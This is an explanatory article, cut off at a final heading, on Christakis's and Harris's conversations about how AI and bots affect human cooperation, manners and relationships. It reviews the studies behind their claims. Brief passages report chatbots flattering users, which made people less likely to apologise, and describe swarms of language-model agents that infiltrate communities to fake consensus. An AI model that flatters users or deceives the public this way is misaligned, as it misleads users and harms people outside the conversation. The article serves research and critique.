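# Nicholas Christakis and Sam Harris on AI and human social life: the Making Sense conversations

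## Who are the two men, and in which conversations did they discuss AI?

Nicholas Christakis is a physician and sociologist at Yale University who studies how people in groups affect one another. Sam Harris is an American author who hosts the podcast *Making Sense*. Christakis has been a guest at least six times since 2017, and he and Harris discussed artificial intelligence in two of those conversations, in October 2017 and March 2026. Christakis is especially interested in whether people become kinder or ruder to one another, and cooperate more or less, once machines take part in their social life. Much of the public argument about AI is instead about what the machines will be able to do, or what they might do to people directly.

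### The two men

Christakis came to the subject from medicine. He said in Harris's *Facing the Crowd* (2017) that he spent 15 years caring for dying patients, first as a hospice doctor on the South Side of Chicago, where most of his patients were poor, and from 2001 in palliative medicine at Harvard. He stopped seeing patients around 2007. He also holds a doctorate in sociology. His official biography, Human Nature Lab's *Nicholas A. Christakis*, lists hospice care, prognosis, the burden on caregivers and widowhood among his earlier research topics. Research on widowhood is network research on the smallest scale, because it examines how one person's death affects another's health.

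Christakis works mainly in network science, the study of the ties among people and what spreads along them. He studies why people form friendships, how ideas, habits and germs spread, and whether researchers can use that knowledge to do good. His lab, which he moved to Yale in 2013, has run public health trials in Honduras, Uganda and India. He explained the idea to Harris by asking whether, if five well-chosen people in a village changed their minds about a health practice, everyone else would copy them. The lab now also puts simple AI programs into groups of people. His books for general readers include *Connected* (2009), written with the political scientist James Fowler, *Blueprint* (2019) and *Apollo's Arrow* (2020), which is about the coronavirus. He has also advised companies, including Consensus AI since 2022.

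Sam Harris has a degree in philosophy from Stanford and a doctorate in neuroscience from the University of California, Los Angeles. His best sellers include *The End of Faith*, *The Moral Landscape* and *Free Will*. He also created a meditation app, Waking Up, which shared its name with his podcast when Christakis first appeared on it. Harris does not do research on AI, but he has warned for years about superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. In their conversations about AI, Christakis mostly reports experiments on much simpler systems.

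### The six conversations

The count of six comes from the Human Nature Lab's *Interviews* pages and the lab's later entries.

Harris recorded the first conversation on 21 September 2017 and released it on 9 October. It lasted nearly an hour and a half, and most of it concerned free speech and campus protest, because a crowd of angry students had surrounded Christakis in a Yale courtyard two years earlier. Bots came up briefly in that part, while the two men were discussing how anonymity makes people less restrained. Christakis described an experiment in which Kevin Munger, then a graduate student at New York University, used fake Twitter accounts to reproach people who had posted racist messages. Harris asked about the work of Christakis's own lab with what he called "a low-level AI" only towards the end. That discussion takes up about four of the transcript's 35 pages, or roughly ten minutes.

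Christakis used those minutes to lay out a research programme. His lab was building what he called "dumb AI", simple agents meant to help people interact, while labs such as the makers of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, were trying to reproduce or surpass human thinking. His basic tool is the bot, a program that takes part in a group or network as if it were a member. Christakis uses the term "hybrid system" for people and machines that act together and affect one another, and his example was a road that human drivers share with driverless cars. Besides the usual engineering question of how to make a driverless car safe, he wanted to know how to program it so that the people in the other cars drive better.

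Harris had once helped to guard the Dalai Lama in France, and he noticed that crowds stayed orderly behind a velvet rope and fell into chaos without one. He suggested that the rope was "the simplest possible bot". That stretches the word, since a rope does not act as a member of the crowd, but it illustrates Christakis's interest in how little it can take to change a group's behaviour. Christakis was aware that such knowledge can also be misused. In a foreign country he would not name, he gave a talk that touched on raising voter turnout. Some listeners questioned him closely afterwards, and he realised that they wanted to lower it.

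The second conversation, Harris's *The Evolution of Culture* (2019), came out on 13 May and was about *Blueprint*. Harris's description does not mention AI. The subject may still have come up in the subscriber-only part, because in 2017 Christakis had held back some unpublished ideas about bots and said he would discuss some of them in the book.

Three conversations about the pandemic followed: Harris's *How Should We Respond to Coronavirus?* (2020) on 10 March, *A Pandemic of Incompetence* (2020) on 27 October, and *What Have We Learned from the Pandemic?* (2021) on 14 December. Their published topic lists include school closures, excess deaths, vaccine mandates and public distrust of experts, but not AI. Each list ends with "other topics", so they may have mentioned AI briefly, but there is no sign of a real discussion.

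The sixth, Harris's *What Is Technology Doing to Us?* (2026), appeared on 24 March 2026. It opens with social media, and Christakis blames the communication technology of the past decade for adding to political polarization, mental illness and surveillance. The two men discuss AI for roughly the last two-fifths of the free portion, or seven to eight minutes. Harris asks where AI is taking people. Christakis declines to side with either the experts who promise a wonderful future or those who fear disaster, saying that this is not his field, and turns to how AI changes human behaviour, which he does study. He contrasts "super smart AI" with "dumb AI" in almost the same words he had used more than eight years earlier. Harris then brings up humanoid robots, and the free portion ends just after Christakis says there are two schools of thought about intimate relations with machines.

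Harris's description lists the harms of communication technology, then AI agents, then humanoid robots, followed by the events at Yale, the Trump administration's treatment of universities and the loss of trust in institutions. The free portion follows that order as far as it goes. The paid portion therefore most likely begins with the rest of the answer about robots and then moves on from AI, though the list doesn't rule out a later return to the subject.

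The "AI agents" in that description are AI systems that act on their own within a task or a social setting. By 2026 many readers will associate the term with programs that write software or book travel, but the Human Nature Lab biography uses "AI agents" and "bots" interchangeably, and a bot is the simplest kind of agent. When Christakis tells Harris that AI agents can improve how groups perform, the evidence he has in mind includes experiments with programs far simpler than a modern chatbot.

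### What anyone can check

The 2017 conversation is the best documented. The Human Nature Lab hosts a full transcript with every speaker labelled. According to a closing note, the transcript was "lightly edited for clarity", so it probably differs slightly from the recording.

Only parts of the 2019 and 2026 episodes are free, and the free part of the 2026 episode lasts about 19 minutes. A machine-made transcript of that part of Making Sense's *What Is Technology Doing to Us?* (2026) doesn't label the speakers, but readers can mostly tell them apart because one man asks the questions and the other describes his lab. The transcript also garbles names, turning the psychologist Jonathan Haidt into "John Height" and, at one point, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, into "Sam Allman". The quotations displayed above the transcript are less reliable than the transcript because several splice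 or reword its sentences.

This leaves less than twenty minutes of freely available conversation about AI, spread over two episodes. Two essays that Christakis wrote between the episodes supply much of the missing argument: Christakis (2019), in *How AI Will Rewire Us*, for *The Atlantic*, and Christakis (2023), in *We need to focus more on the social effects of AI*, for *The Economist*. We can learn from them what he thought in those years, but not what he told Harris behind the paywall.

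### The social suite

Beneath the argument about AI lies a theory of human nature, the subject of *Blueprint* and of the 2019 conversation. Christakis holds that natural selection has shaped human societies as well as human bodies and minds. Societies differ in countless ways, but he thinks they share a core, because people everywhere inherit the same social capacities. He calls these the "social suite" and counts eight:

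- the capacity to have an individual identity and to recognise other people's
- love for partners and offspring
- friendship
- social networks
- cooperation
- preference for one's own group
- mild hierarchy, meaning that some people have more standing than others but relative equality prevails
- social learning and teaching

Some of these are rarer in nature than they sound. Christakis told Harris in 2017 that very few animals form lasting bonds with others that are neither kin nor mates, as people do with friends; the exceptions are elephants, some whales and some other primates. The suite also includes preference for one's own group, which can mean hostility to outsiders. For AI, social learning matters most. People save themselves a great deal of trial and error by copying what they see others do. Cooperation depends on similar attentiveness, because many people contribute to a common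 effort only while they see others contributing.

If people copy and respond to whoever is around them, a machine that acts like a member of the group can change how they behave, including towards each other. Christakis draws this conclusion himself in the *Atlantic* essay. He writes that machines which look and act like people "may change how loving or friendly or kind we are", and he means kindness among people as well as kindness to the machines.

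In the essay, he also argues that cities, the printing press, the telephone and the internet changed how people live or communicate but left the social suite as it was. He expects AI to be different and potentially more disruptive because it enters social life in something like the role of a person. A bot can talk to people itself instead of carrying one person's voice to another, as a telephone does.

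If the suite is ancient and sturdy enough to have survived the internet, it is unclear why chatbots should undermine it. Part of the answer is that the inherited capacity to cooperate will hardly change in a few decades, but social norms can shift quickly. These shared expectations about how people should behave toward one another also affect whether people in a given group actually cooperate. In one of his lab's experiments, a few selfish bots were enough to make generous players stop sharing within a single game. Such evidence supports a claim about behaviour and norms, but it does not show that AI can alter the underlying capacities. Some of the essay's more sweeping phrases blur this difference.

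Christakis's remarks in 2026 fit this reading. He told Harris that communication technologies had done harm by exploiting "very fundamental human desires". So a technology can hurt people by working through the social suite without damaging it. His essay gives an example from the 2016 US presidential election, when Twitter users passed on messages from malicious Russian accounts, some of them run by bots. Christakis argues that the bots took advantage of people's readiness to cooperate and to teach one another, and so reached users who had never dealt with them directly. He also concludes that the bots helped to polarize the electorate. The retweets are good evidence that the messages spread, but they do not show that readers changed their minds, which this conclusion requires.

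Christakis thinks evolution equipped people to live together long before they had governments, so they didn't need the collective agreement that the philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought was necessary to keep them from cruelty and disorder. But evolution is far too slow to equip people for life with robots, so he suggests they may need a social contract with machines. He also has ordinary regulation in mind. The law requires cars to have brake lights largely for the sake of the drivers behind them, and he wants the designers of AI to consider bystanders in the same way.

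In *The Economist*, Christakis asks governments to examine whether AI systems are "aligned with human social interests". This is a wider test than the usual one in AI safety, where alignment ordinarily means getting an AI system to pursue the goals and respect the limits that people intend. A voice assistant that obeys curt commands would pass the usual test because it does what its owner wants, but it would fail Christakis's if the owner's children picked up the habit and started ordering their classmates about. He calls for more safety testing but does not say how a regulator would measure such an effect.

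## Can simple bots help people work together?

Christakis wants governments to test how AI affects the way people treat one another, and his own lab has spent years running small tests of that kind. In some of them, simple bots helped people work together, at least for a few minutes in games the researchers designed. But most of the bots the lab tried made no clear difference, and Christakis mostly leaves those out when he describes the work to general audiences.

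### Dumb AI as a catalyst

In the 2017 conversation with Harris, Christakis asked whether "a very simple, dumb, trivial agent" could help a group out of a social trap, in which people acting together end up working against their own interests. He had in mind groups that need to share, coordinate or evacuate in a disaster.

On Making Sense in 2026, he compared such an agent to platinum in an organic chemistry reaction. As a catalyst, platinum speeds up a reaction between other substances without becoming part of the product. Likewise, the people in the group are already smart enough to solve their problem, and the bot only helps them do it together. But the choice of metal matters in chemistry, and the details of the lab's bots mattered just as much.

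### The colour game

In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (2017), Shirado and Christakis tested the idea on 4,000 people recruited online and sorted into 230 small networks. Hirokazu Shirado was then at Yale and is now a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University.

Each network had 20 positions. Players saw only their own colour and those of their direct neighbours, and they could switch between green, orange and purple at any time. The group had five minutes to reach an arrangement in which no two neighbours shared a colour. Every network had at least six solutions, but some had thousands, so some games were much easier than others by chance.

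In 30 networks, people filled all 20 positions. In 180 others, three bots replaced three of the people, and the researchers didn't tell the players. A bot acted every 1.5 seconds, about as fast as a person. Its basic rule was to switch to the colour least common among its neighbours, or to keep its colour if it already had that one. The researchers added error, which they call noise, by making some bots pick a colour at random 10% or 30% of the time. The other bots always followed the rule. The bots occupied the best-connected positions in the network, the least-connected ones or random ones. The three noise levels and three placements made nine set-ups, with 20 networks each.

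The results below come from the paper's supplement. Each cell gives the number of groups that finished and the median time, with unfinished games counted as 300 seconds. Among the groups without bots, 20 of 30 finished, and the median was 232.4 seconds.

| Position of the bots | No error | 10% error | 30% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-connected | 12 of 20; 170.6 s | 17 of 20; 103.1 s | 10 of 20; 298.1 s |
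| Random | 9 of 20; 300.0 s | 11 of 20; 269.1 s | 10 of 20; 297.3 s |
| Least-connected | 10 of 20; 267.2 s | 13 of 20; 159.3 s | 14 of 20; 70.6 s |

Only bots with 10% error in the best-connected positions clearly improved on groups without bots, cutting the median time by 55.6%. Seven of the nine set-ups with bots had a lower success rate than the groups without them, but none of those differences was statistically significant. Groups with the most erratic bots in the least-connected positions had the shortest median time, but six of those 20 groups never finished, and that short time could easily be due to chance.

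With nine comparisons, one might look good by chance. Shirado and Christakis first tested whether the conditions differed at all, and they did (p = 0.024). The best-performing set-up then differed from people alone at p = 0.015, but a strict correction for nine comparisons would require about 0.0056. The result narrowly meets that standard when the analysis adjusts for how difficult each network was (p = 0.005). I think the effect is probably real but needs replication.

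The successful bots helped about as much as giving groups part of a solution. In 20 further networks, the researchers fixed the three best-connected positions at colours from a known solution, and 18 groups finished. The bots didn't need to know a solution, but the researchers needed a map of the network to place them, and someone who wants to help a real group may not have one. Ten per cent noise from bots in central positions won't necessarily work in other networks. In a commentary on the experiment, the economist Simon Gächter suggested using the same approach to find the right location and level of noise for them.

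On air, Christakis was right about the size of the groups and the value of a little error. He told Harris that groups got paid only if they solved the puzzle, but everyone received $2 for turning up, plus a bonus of up to $3 that shrank with time. He also left out that the bots' position mattered. In his *Atlantic* essay, Christakis wrote that groups with mistake-prone bots "consistently outperformed" groups with error-free ones, but in the best-connected positions, bots with 30% error did worse than bots with none.

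### Why mistakes help

Christakis explained the result to Harris with a story. Four people stand among hills, blindfolded and handcuffed together, facing north, south, east and west. They have to find the highest mountain. Each takes a step and reports whether it goes up or down, and the group moves uphill. They stop when every step leads down, but they have probably only climbed the nearest hill. If they sometimes step downhill anyway, say 10% of the time, they can cross a valley and try another slope.

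The top of the nearest hill is a local optimum, a solution better than those near it but worse than the best one available. A colour game with six players and two colours can get stuck in the same way. Suppose Ann and Ben are neighbours, and each has two other neighbours who are connected to nobody else. Ann and Ben are orange and the other four are green, so the only clash is between Ann and Ben. If Ann turns green, she stops clashing with Ben but starts clashing with her two other neighbours, and the number of clashes rises from one to two. Ben faces the same choice, and the other four have no reason to change colour.

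Yet the puzzle has a solution. Suppose Ann turns green by mistake. If one of her green neighbours responds by turning orange before she changes back, green becomes the best colour for Ann. Her other green neighbour then turns orange too. The number of clashes goes from one to two, back to one, and then to zero.

The bots also changed how people played. Without bots, people took about 4% of their chances to make a move that increased their clashes. Error-free bots in the best-connected positions made people less erratic, and groups stayed stuck for longer. Bots with 30% error spread too much disorder. Bots with 10% error made the central players more adventurous and the outlying players steadier, and clashes that nobody could fix alone ended sooner, even between people who had no bot as a neighbour. This is the study's best support for Christakis's larger claim that a machine can change how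 people deal with one another.

People were less satisfied with their neighbours' play when those neighbours included noisier bots. The game stops as soon as the last clash disappears, so an erratic bot can't spoil a finished solution. At work, people have to keep a good arrangement going, and an erratic bot could disrupt it.

Christakis still promotes the idea. The Human Nature Lab (2026) advertised his May appearance on the podcast *Brave New World* by suggesting that a little artificial noise might be what people need.

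### Generosity and free riders

Everyone in the colour game wanted the same outcome, but cooperation is harder when each person gains by leaving others to contribute. In 2017 Christakis mentioned that his lab was testing a "separation bot", which reduced the connections between groups. Shirado and Christakis's 2020 paper, *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, probably reports the results of that work.

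They put people in groups of 16 for a game of 30 rounds. In each round, a player could pay five cents per neighbour to give every neighbour ten cents, or pay nothing. Players could also occasionally make or break a tie. In groups without bots, the share of people who cooperated fell from 65.1% to 36.4%, a decline typical of such games.

The researchers then connected each player to one bot. Bots that offered people the chance to drop a free rider raised cooperation from 60.4% to 79.4%. Bots that offered introductions to cooperative players did not help, and cooperation in those groups fell from 69.9% to 31.7%. Bots that set a good example, by always cooperating or by copying their neighbour's last move, did little to change the decline.

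This happens because people cooperate more when a larger share of their neighbours do. Dropping a free rider raises that share, while introducing a free rider to a generous player lowers the generous player's share. The method is a mild form of ostracism, and Shirado and Christakis warn that the tight clusters it can produce may encourage group-think. The exact percentages are uncertain because each condition had only eight groups.

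Christakis's claim about selfish bots is harder to trace. He wrote in *The Atlantic* that about two-thirds of the players in a similar game began generously, and that a few free-riding bots eventually made them stop cooperating altogether. He repeated this in *The Economist* and gave the totals as 1,024 people in 64 groups. The 2020 experiment had the same totals, but Shirado and Christakis report no selfish bots in it. Christakis also wrote in *The Economist* that cooperative artificial partners made people kinder, but the always-cooperating bots in the 2020 experiment did not have that effect.

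Neither essay names a paper, so he may have had other work in mind. One candidate is a 2023 study of resource sharing with "stingy bots", listed in Shirado's *AI-Powered Individualism and Relational AI* (2025). The essays also don't say how similar groups fared without selfish bots. In 2020, cooperation fell by nearly half with no bots present, so a decline is little evidence that selfish bots did harm unless it is steeper than that.

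The effect is plausible nonetheless. In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) added artificial players to a game of this type and had them give either everything or nothing. They found that people generally behaved like conditional cooperators, who give when those around them give.

The lab has also worked with a physical robot. Margaret Traeger had groups of three people solve a problem alongside a small humanoid, in a project Christakis described on the podcast The Creative Process. Some of the robots told corny jokes or admitted mistakes. According to the *Atlantic* essay, people whose robot admitted its mistakes talked and laughed more, consoled teammates who made mistakes, and collaborated better than people whose robot made only bland remarks.

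### Rebuking racists on Twitter

Christakis's favourite example from outside his own lab was Kevin Munger's experiment with fake Twitter accounts. As Christakis remembered it, reminding abusive users that there was a real person at the other end was "always helpful". He told Harris that the effect lasted for months.

The published result is much narrower. In *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted*, Munger (2016) studied white men who had used a racist slur against another user. The accounts that rebuked them appeared to belong to a white man or a black man, with many followers or few. Only rebukes from the apparent white man with many followers significantly reduced the use of the slur, and the effect lasted a month. The 50 men in that condition used it an estimated 186 fewer times in total, or just under four fewer times each.

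All the accounts sent the same message, so its appeal to common humanity can't explain why only one of them worked. The sender's apparent status and race seem to have mattered more. The reduction also appeared only among anonymous users. Men who gave some identifying information used more slurs after a rebuke from the black account with few followers. Christakis was more careful in his 2019 essay, where he wrote that the method worked "under certain circumstances".

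This also hardly counts as evidence about AI, because Munger ran the accounts himself. Christakis acknowledged to Harris that they were closer to "sock puppets", meaning false identities that a person controls.

### Cars that change how people drive

Driverless cars were Christakis's main example of machines and people sharing a space. In the *Atlantic* essay, he worried that a car moving at a perfectly steady speed might lull the drivers around it into paying less attention further down the road. He acknowledged that it might also teach them to drive better.

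He may have returned to this in the paid part of the 2026 episode. A machine-written summary of the Making Sense conversation says he suggested that driverless cars should sometimes brake and accelerate unnecessarily to keep people alert, and it mentions the robotaxi company Waymo. The summary is weak evidence, since it places some remarks after the 100th minute of a 66-minute episode. If he did say it, he was stretching a result about colour puzzles, where an unexpected wrong colour delays a player by seconds, to driving, where unexpected braking can cause a crash.

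The lab's own driving experiment tested what happens when a car takes over part of the driving, though none of the cars were driverless. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) had 300 people steer small robotic cars over the internet. Two cars faced each other on a single road for ten rounds. Drivers earned more the sooner they reached the other end, but leaving the road to let the other car pass cut their speed by 75%.

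With manual driving, one driver gave way in 34.6% of rounds. Automatic braking raised that to 48.6%. Automatic steering, which swerved the cars apart at the last moment, reduced collisions but cut that figure to 4.7%, and no pair took turns. When the researchers let drivers send "Go ahead" and "Thank you" messages, turn-taking rose from 5.3% to 24.7% with manual driving and stayed at zero with automatic steering.

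A made-up example shows why. Suppose an unobstructed run earns 10 points, swerving by hand loses 4, and a crash leaves both drivers with nothing. Drivers who take turns swerving earn 10 and 6, an average of 8. If the cars can swerve automatically and lose only 3 points, a driver who goes straight earns 7 when the other does the same and 10 when the other gives way. A driver who swerves by hand earns 6 either way. Both drivers therefore go straight every time and earn 7, less than the 8 they would average by taking turns.

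Drivers with automatic steering were therefore responding sensibly to new incentives, so their behaviour alone doesn't show that a norm had broken down. Pairs who lost the automatic steering halfway through provide better evidence, because the bad effects persisted, though the researchers could follow these pairs for only five more rounds. In *The Economist*, Christakis wrote that "auto-steering or auto-braking" eroded reciprocity, but the experiment supports this only for steering. Automatic braking made people more willing to give way.

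The steering system was as simple as the helpful bots, yet it did harm, which counts against the slogan about dumb AI. The researchers think the difference is whether a machine supports people's decisions or replaces them, and I find that more convincing than any contrast between dumb and smart machines.

### Newer AI and misuse

Nearly all of this evidence comes from strangers paid to play short games. Colleagues, by contrast, have histories, bosses and reputations, and can talk to each other. The bots could also do very little. A colour bot could only change colour, and its programmers could set its error rate with a single number. An agent built on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, can argue, flatter and explain.

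The lab's recent work doesn't show that the benefit carries over to language-model agents. *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (2025), by Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues including Christakis, found that AI assistance made people more self-centred and outweighed the reciprocity that a more realistic setting encouraged, which fits the driving result. Shirado's list of projects also includes a 2025 experiment on cooperation between groups in which a language model suggested messages. That is closer to the AI people now use, but the model helped people write messages rather than joining the group as a member. For now, the 2017 result is only a reason to run the experiment with language-model agents.

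Harmful uses may come before the experiment. Christakis told Harris in 2017 that his kind of research could be misused, and he and 21 co-authors have since warned about a much more capable technology. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) describes groups of language-model agents that coordinate on their own, infiltrate communities and create a false impression of consensus. Schroeder and colleagues posted a first version in May 2025. They want practical mechanisms against such swarms and doubt that voluntary compliance will be enough.

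Labelling the bots is one obvious protection, but the lab's experiments give some reason to doubt that it would be enough. In a follow-up to the colour game with 340 more people, Shirado and Christakis told the players which neighbours were bots. The groups took longer, 153.4 seconds against 103.1, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the 2020 game, the bots that helped people drop free riders still worked when everyone knew they were bots. Those bots were benign, though, and people might resist a hostile one more firmly.

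## What do machines do to children's manners, to norms and to trust?

The bots in the lab's games affected the people playing alongside them. Christakis also worries that machines affect people who never use them, and his usual example is a child with a voice assistant.

### The voice-assistant example

On Making Sense in 2026, Christakis said that a company making a digital assistant such as Amazon's Alexa cares about how its customers get on with the device. Nobody would buy one that required an apology for the interruption before giving the forecast, so the company builds one that responds to "Alexa, weather". Children get used to giving it orders at home, he said, and are then rude to other children on the playground.

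Christakis had told nearly the same story in *The Economist* in 2023, where he used the term "social spillovers" for habits that carry over from dealing with machines into dealing with people. In the *Atlantic* essay, he also uses the economists' word "externalities", meaning harms to people outside a transaction, and compares them to polluted water and second-hand smoke. The child who is treated rudely in the playground didn't buy the assistant, and the manufacturer pays nothing for the harm to her, so it has little reason to prevent it.

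Companies do have some reason to discourage rudeness in children, because the parents who mind it are their customers. BYU Marriott's *Are Siri and Alexa making us ruder?* (2019) reports that Google and Amazon both responded to parents' concerns with features that thank or compliment children who ask politely. Christakis's argument works better for harms that buyers don't notice or object to.

Harris asked whether any research showed that children who bark orders at bots become less socially appropriate. "We haven't looked at that specifically," Christakis replied. He called the story just an example, and said he thought others had studied the question and found results that supported his view.

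### What children carry over

The research on children only partly supports him. In *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?*, Hiniker, Wang and colleagues (2021) invited 22 children aged five to ten to chat with an animated agent on a tablet. A researcher controlled the agent remotely. Whenever the agent began speaking very slowly, the children could speed it up by saying "bungo", a made-up word it had taught them. Then a second agent slowed its speech in the same way, as did the child's parent and finally a researcher the child had never met.

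All 22 children learned the word "bungo", and 17 used it with the second agent. Three parents forgot to slow their speech in time. Of the other 19 children, 13 said "bungo" to their parents, usually as a joke. One girl beamed at her mother and said, "You're not a robot, mama!" Only four of the 22 said it to the unfamiliar researcher. Most of the rest waited patiently while she slowly asked the question.

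So children can pick up a habit from a machine and use it with their family within an hour, but they adjust it to whoever is listening. That is some comfort to parents, but the study is a weak test of the playground story because "bungo" isn't a rude word, the parents were deliberately imitating the machine, and a single session can't reproduce years of giving orders. The study also didn't include other children, the people Christakis is worried about, so it doesn't show whether a child would treat a classmate more like a parent or more like a strange adult. Hiniker told GeekWire that assistants might still influence children's habits in subtle ways.

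### What adults carry over

In *Thank You, Siri*, Burton and Gaskin (2019) surveyed and observed 274 young adults to measure their politeness in general and towards digital assistants. They expected one to affect the other but, as BYU Marriott reported, found little reason to worry. However, the assistants of 2019 were poor at conversation, and the participants' habits had mostly formed already. Burton and Gaskin thought that children would give a different result.

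Experiments with newer systems do find spillovers. *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (Tey, Mazar and colleagues, 2024) reports two preregistered studies in which 1,261 adults spent two and a half minutes inventing a funny caption with a partner. The partner was always GPT-4, but some participants believed it was a person called Alex. Everyone then rated a stranger's caption, and those who thought they had worked with an AI gave marks that were, on average, a little over 0.2 standard deviations lower. At that difference, a randomly chosen person from the AI group would rate the caption more harshly than one from the other group roughly 56% of the time.

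Margaret Traeger, who ran the lab's experiment with the joking robot, has since tested whether interacting with a bot affects how people later cooperate with each other. In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, Harrell and Traeger (2025) had 4,171 American adults play ten rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. They told some players that their partner was a bot and others that it was a person, but a program always made the partner's moves. Everyone then played ten rounds with a real person they hadn't met.

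Having a "bot" as the first partner cut the odds of cooperating with the new person by about half in the first study and by about a quarter in the second. Cutting the odds by a quarter would lower a cooperation rate of 60%, for example, to about 53%. The second figure is more reliable, because players in the first study who had faced a bot were also more likely to doubt that their new partner was human.

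People also cooperated more with the stranger if their first partner had reciprocated cooperation than if that partner had played at random. Whether they believed the first partner was a bot or a person made no significant difference. In the second study, this benefit faded by about the fifth round, while the harm from a first partner who always defected appeared by the fourth round and lasted to the end. These results are better evidence for what Christakis wrote about selfish and kind bots than his lab's own 2020 experiment is.

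Both experiments compare a supposed AI partner with a supposed human one. Neither includes people who had no partner, so the results could mean that dealing with AI makes people colder or that dealing with a person makes them warmer. The difference matters for children at home, because a child who asks Alexa about the weather might otherwise have asked a parent or looked out of the window.

The closest test of whether barking orders at a machine makes people ruder to each other is *How Human is AI?* (Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges, 2026). The researchers asked American supervisors to praise ChatGPT, blame it, express anger at it or stay neutral while working with it. The supervisors then answered an email from a subordinate who had forgotten a testing step. The researchers excluded 19 people who had pasted the task into an AI, identified by a hidden instruction to use the word "oblivious".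 In the remaining 151 replies, people who had blamed ChatGPT were more hostile than people who had praised it. Praise may have reduced hostility as much as blame increased it, and the people who blamed ChatGPT had just spent several minutes being unpleasant on instruction.

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, review this research under the name "norm leakage". They say it is unclear how long the effects last or how large they are outside the laboratory, and they list differences by age among the questions still to study. They also acknowledge that some people may practise patience on AI. Christakis was therefore broadly right about spillovers in adults, at least over a few minutes, but his claim about the playground was a guess.

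Flattery may be a better example for Christakis's argument than rudeness. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes a study in which chatbots were 49% more likely than people to affirm a user's existing view. Advice from a flattering chatbot made people less likely to apologise and more convinced that they were right. Customers enjoy the flattery, but it also harms people who aren't customers, such as someone who never gets an apology. Christakis wrote in 2019 that commercial pressure leads designers to make devices that help people feel better without helping them face painful truths.

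### Companions and loneliness

The *Atlantic* essay also mentions parents' fear that children's relationships with machines will interfere with their relationships with people. Many young people now have something like a relationship with a machine. In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice (Gault, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, 2026). In a survey of people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland, nearly half had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot (Insurance Journal, *Young Europeans Turn to AI Chatbots for Emotional Support, Survey Shows*, 2026).

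Most people who use AI companions have human friends as well. About 93% of Gallup's respondents reported at least one strong in-person friendship, so even if everyone else had an AI companion, nearly four in five companion users would still have a close friend. Those who used AI as a friend did report more loneliness, but Gallup's researchers say they can't determine whether lonely people turn to AI, whether AI affects their social lives or whether other circumstances explain the link.

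Following people over time helps a little. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) tracked more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. According to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026), the research pretty clearly didn't show that talking to a chatbot makes people less lonely.

A randomised experiment provides firmer evidence, though about everyday use more than companionship. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became modestly less lonely, met more people in person and spent more time socialising. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they resumed using AI. Participants knew how long they had to abstain, which may have affected how they reported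 their feelings.

Most of these people had used AI mainly to get work done. Participants said that during the break they asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI. An assistant can reduce someone's contact with other people just by being easier to ask than a colleague, and a courteous assistant might reduce it just as much.

### Humanoid robots

Harris then asked on Making Sense about robots that look human, which he assumed engineers will eventually make convincing. He brought up *Westworld*, a television series about a theme park where guests can do what they like to lifelike robots. Some years earlier, he and the psychologist Paul Bloom had concluded that such a park probably couldn't exist, because only a psychopath would go on holiday to rape and kill perfect copies of people and then tell friends about the fun. Normal people wouldn't want the experience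 of being "a moral monster". If they had it anyway, Harris expected it to damage how they felt about themselves and how others saw them.

This argument depends on what the act would reveal about the guest and do to him, whether or not the robots can suffer. But revulsion protects people only if they feel it at the start, and few habits start with an atrocity. People who are merely curt with a household robot don't feel the revulsion that would warn them.

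Harris was more hopeful about ordinary dealings with robots. He expected people's "social graces" to gradually return once they were making demands of something that looked human, and said he already finds himself typing "please" to chatbots. Tey and colleagues' results suggest that people can say "please" and still treat a partner as a tool. People who thought they were working with an AI were not significantly less polite than those who thought they had a human partner, but they were clearly more demanding.

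A human appearance could also make matters worse. Burton and Gaskin predicted that robots with expressive eyes and arms would affect human relations more, because people would more readily attribute emotion to them. Gu and colleagues cite work by Kim and McGill, who found that when artificial agents show social and emotional abilities, observers come to see real people as more like machines. Observers then see people as less human and become more tolerant of mistreating them. The worst design might therefore be a robot that is human enough for habits to carry over to people but not human enough to bring out good manners. Nobody has yet tested this with the robots Harris has in mind.

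Christakis answered that he didn't know either and could only speculate along with Harris. He recalled a book called "something like *Love and Sex with Robots*". The free portion of the conversation ends just after he says there are "two schools of thought" about intimate relations with machines.

Christakis wrote about the subject seven years earlier in the *Atlantic* essay, where he contrasts the views of the anthropologist Kathleen Richardson, director of the Campaign Against Sex Robots, and David Levy, who wrote the 2007 book. Richardson warns that the robots will be dehumanising, that users may withdraw from real intimacy, and that people might then treat one another as instruments too. Levy points out that robots carry no risk of disease or unwanted pregnancy, and he thinks that practising without shame could make people better lovers. He predicts that sex with robots will become ethically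 acceptable and sometimes even expected.

Christakis doesn't choose between Levy and Richardson in the essay. He would judge the robots by their effect on relations between people, which is what Levy and Richardson disagree about. But he worries more generally that AI could make human relationships shallower, less reciprocal or more narcissistic, which puts him somewhat closer to Richardson. Opinion also differs by age. Dawn's *Survey finds generational gap in attitudes to AI romance* (2026) reported on a survey of nearly 10,000 people in six large economies, in which almost half of young adults thought AI romance would improve human happiness within a decade, compared with a quarter of those aged 55 and over.

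### Anonymity, AI slop and reputable sources

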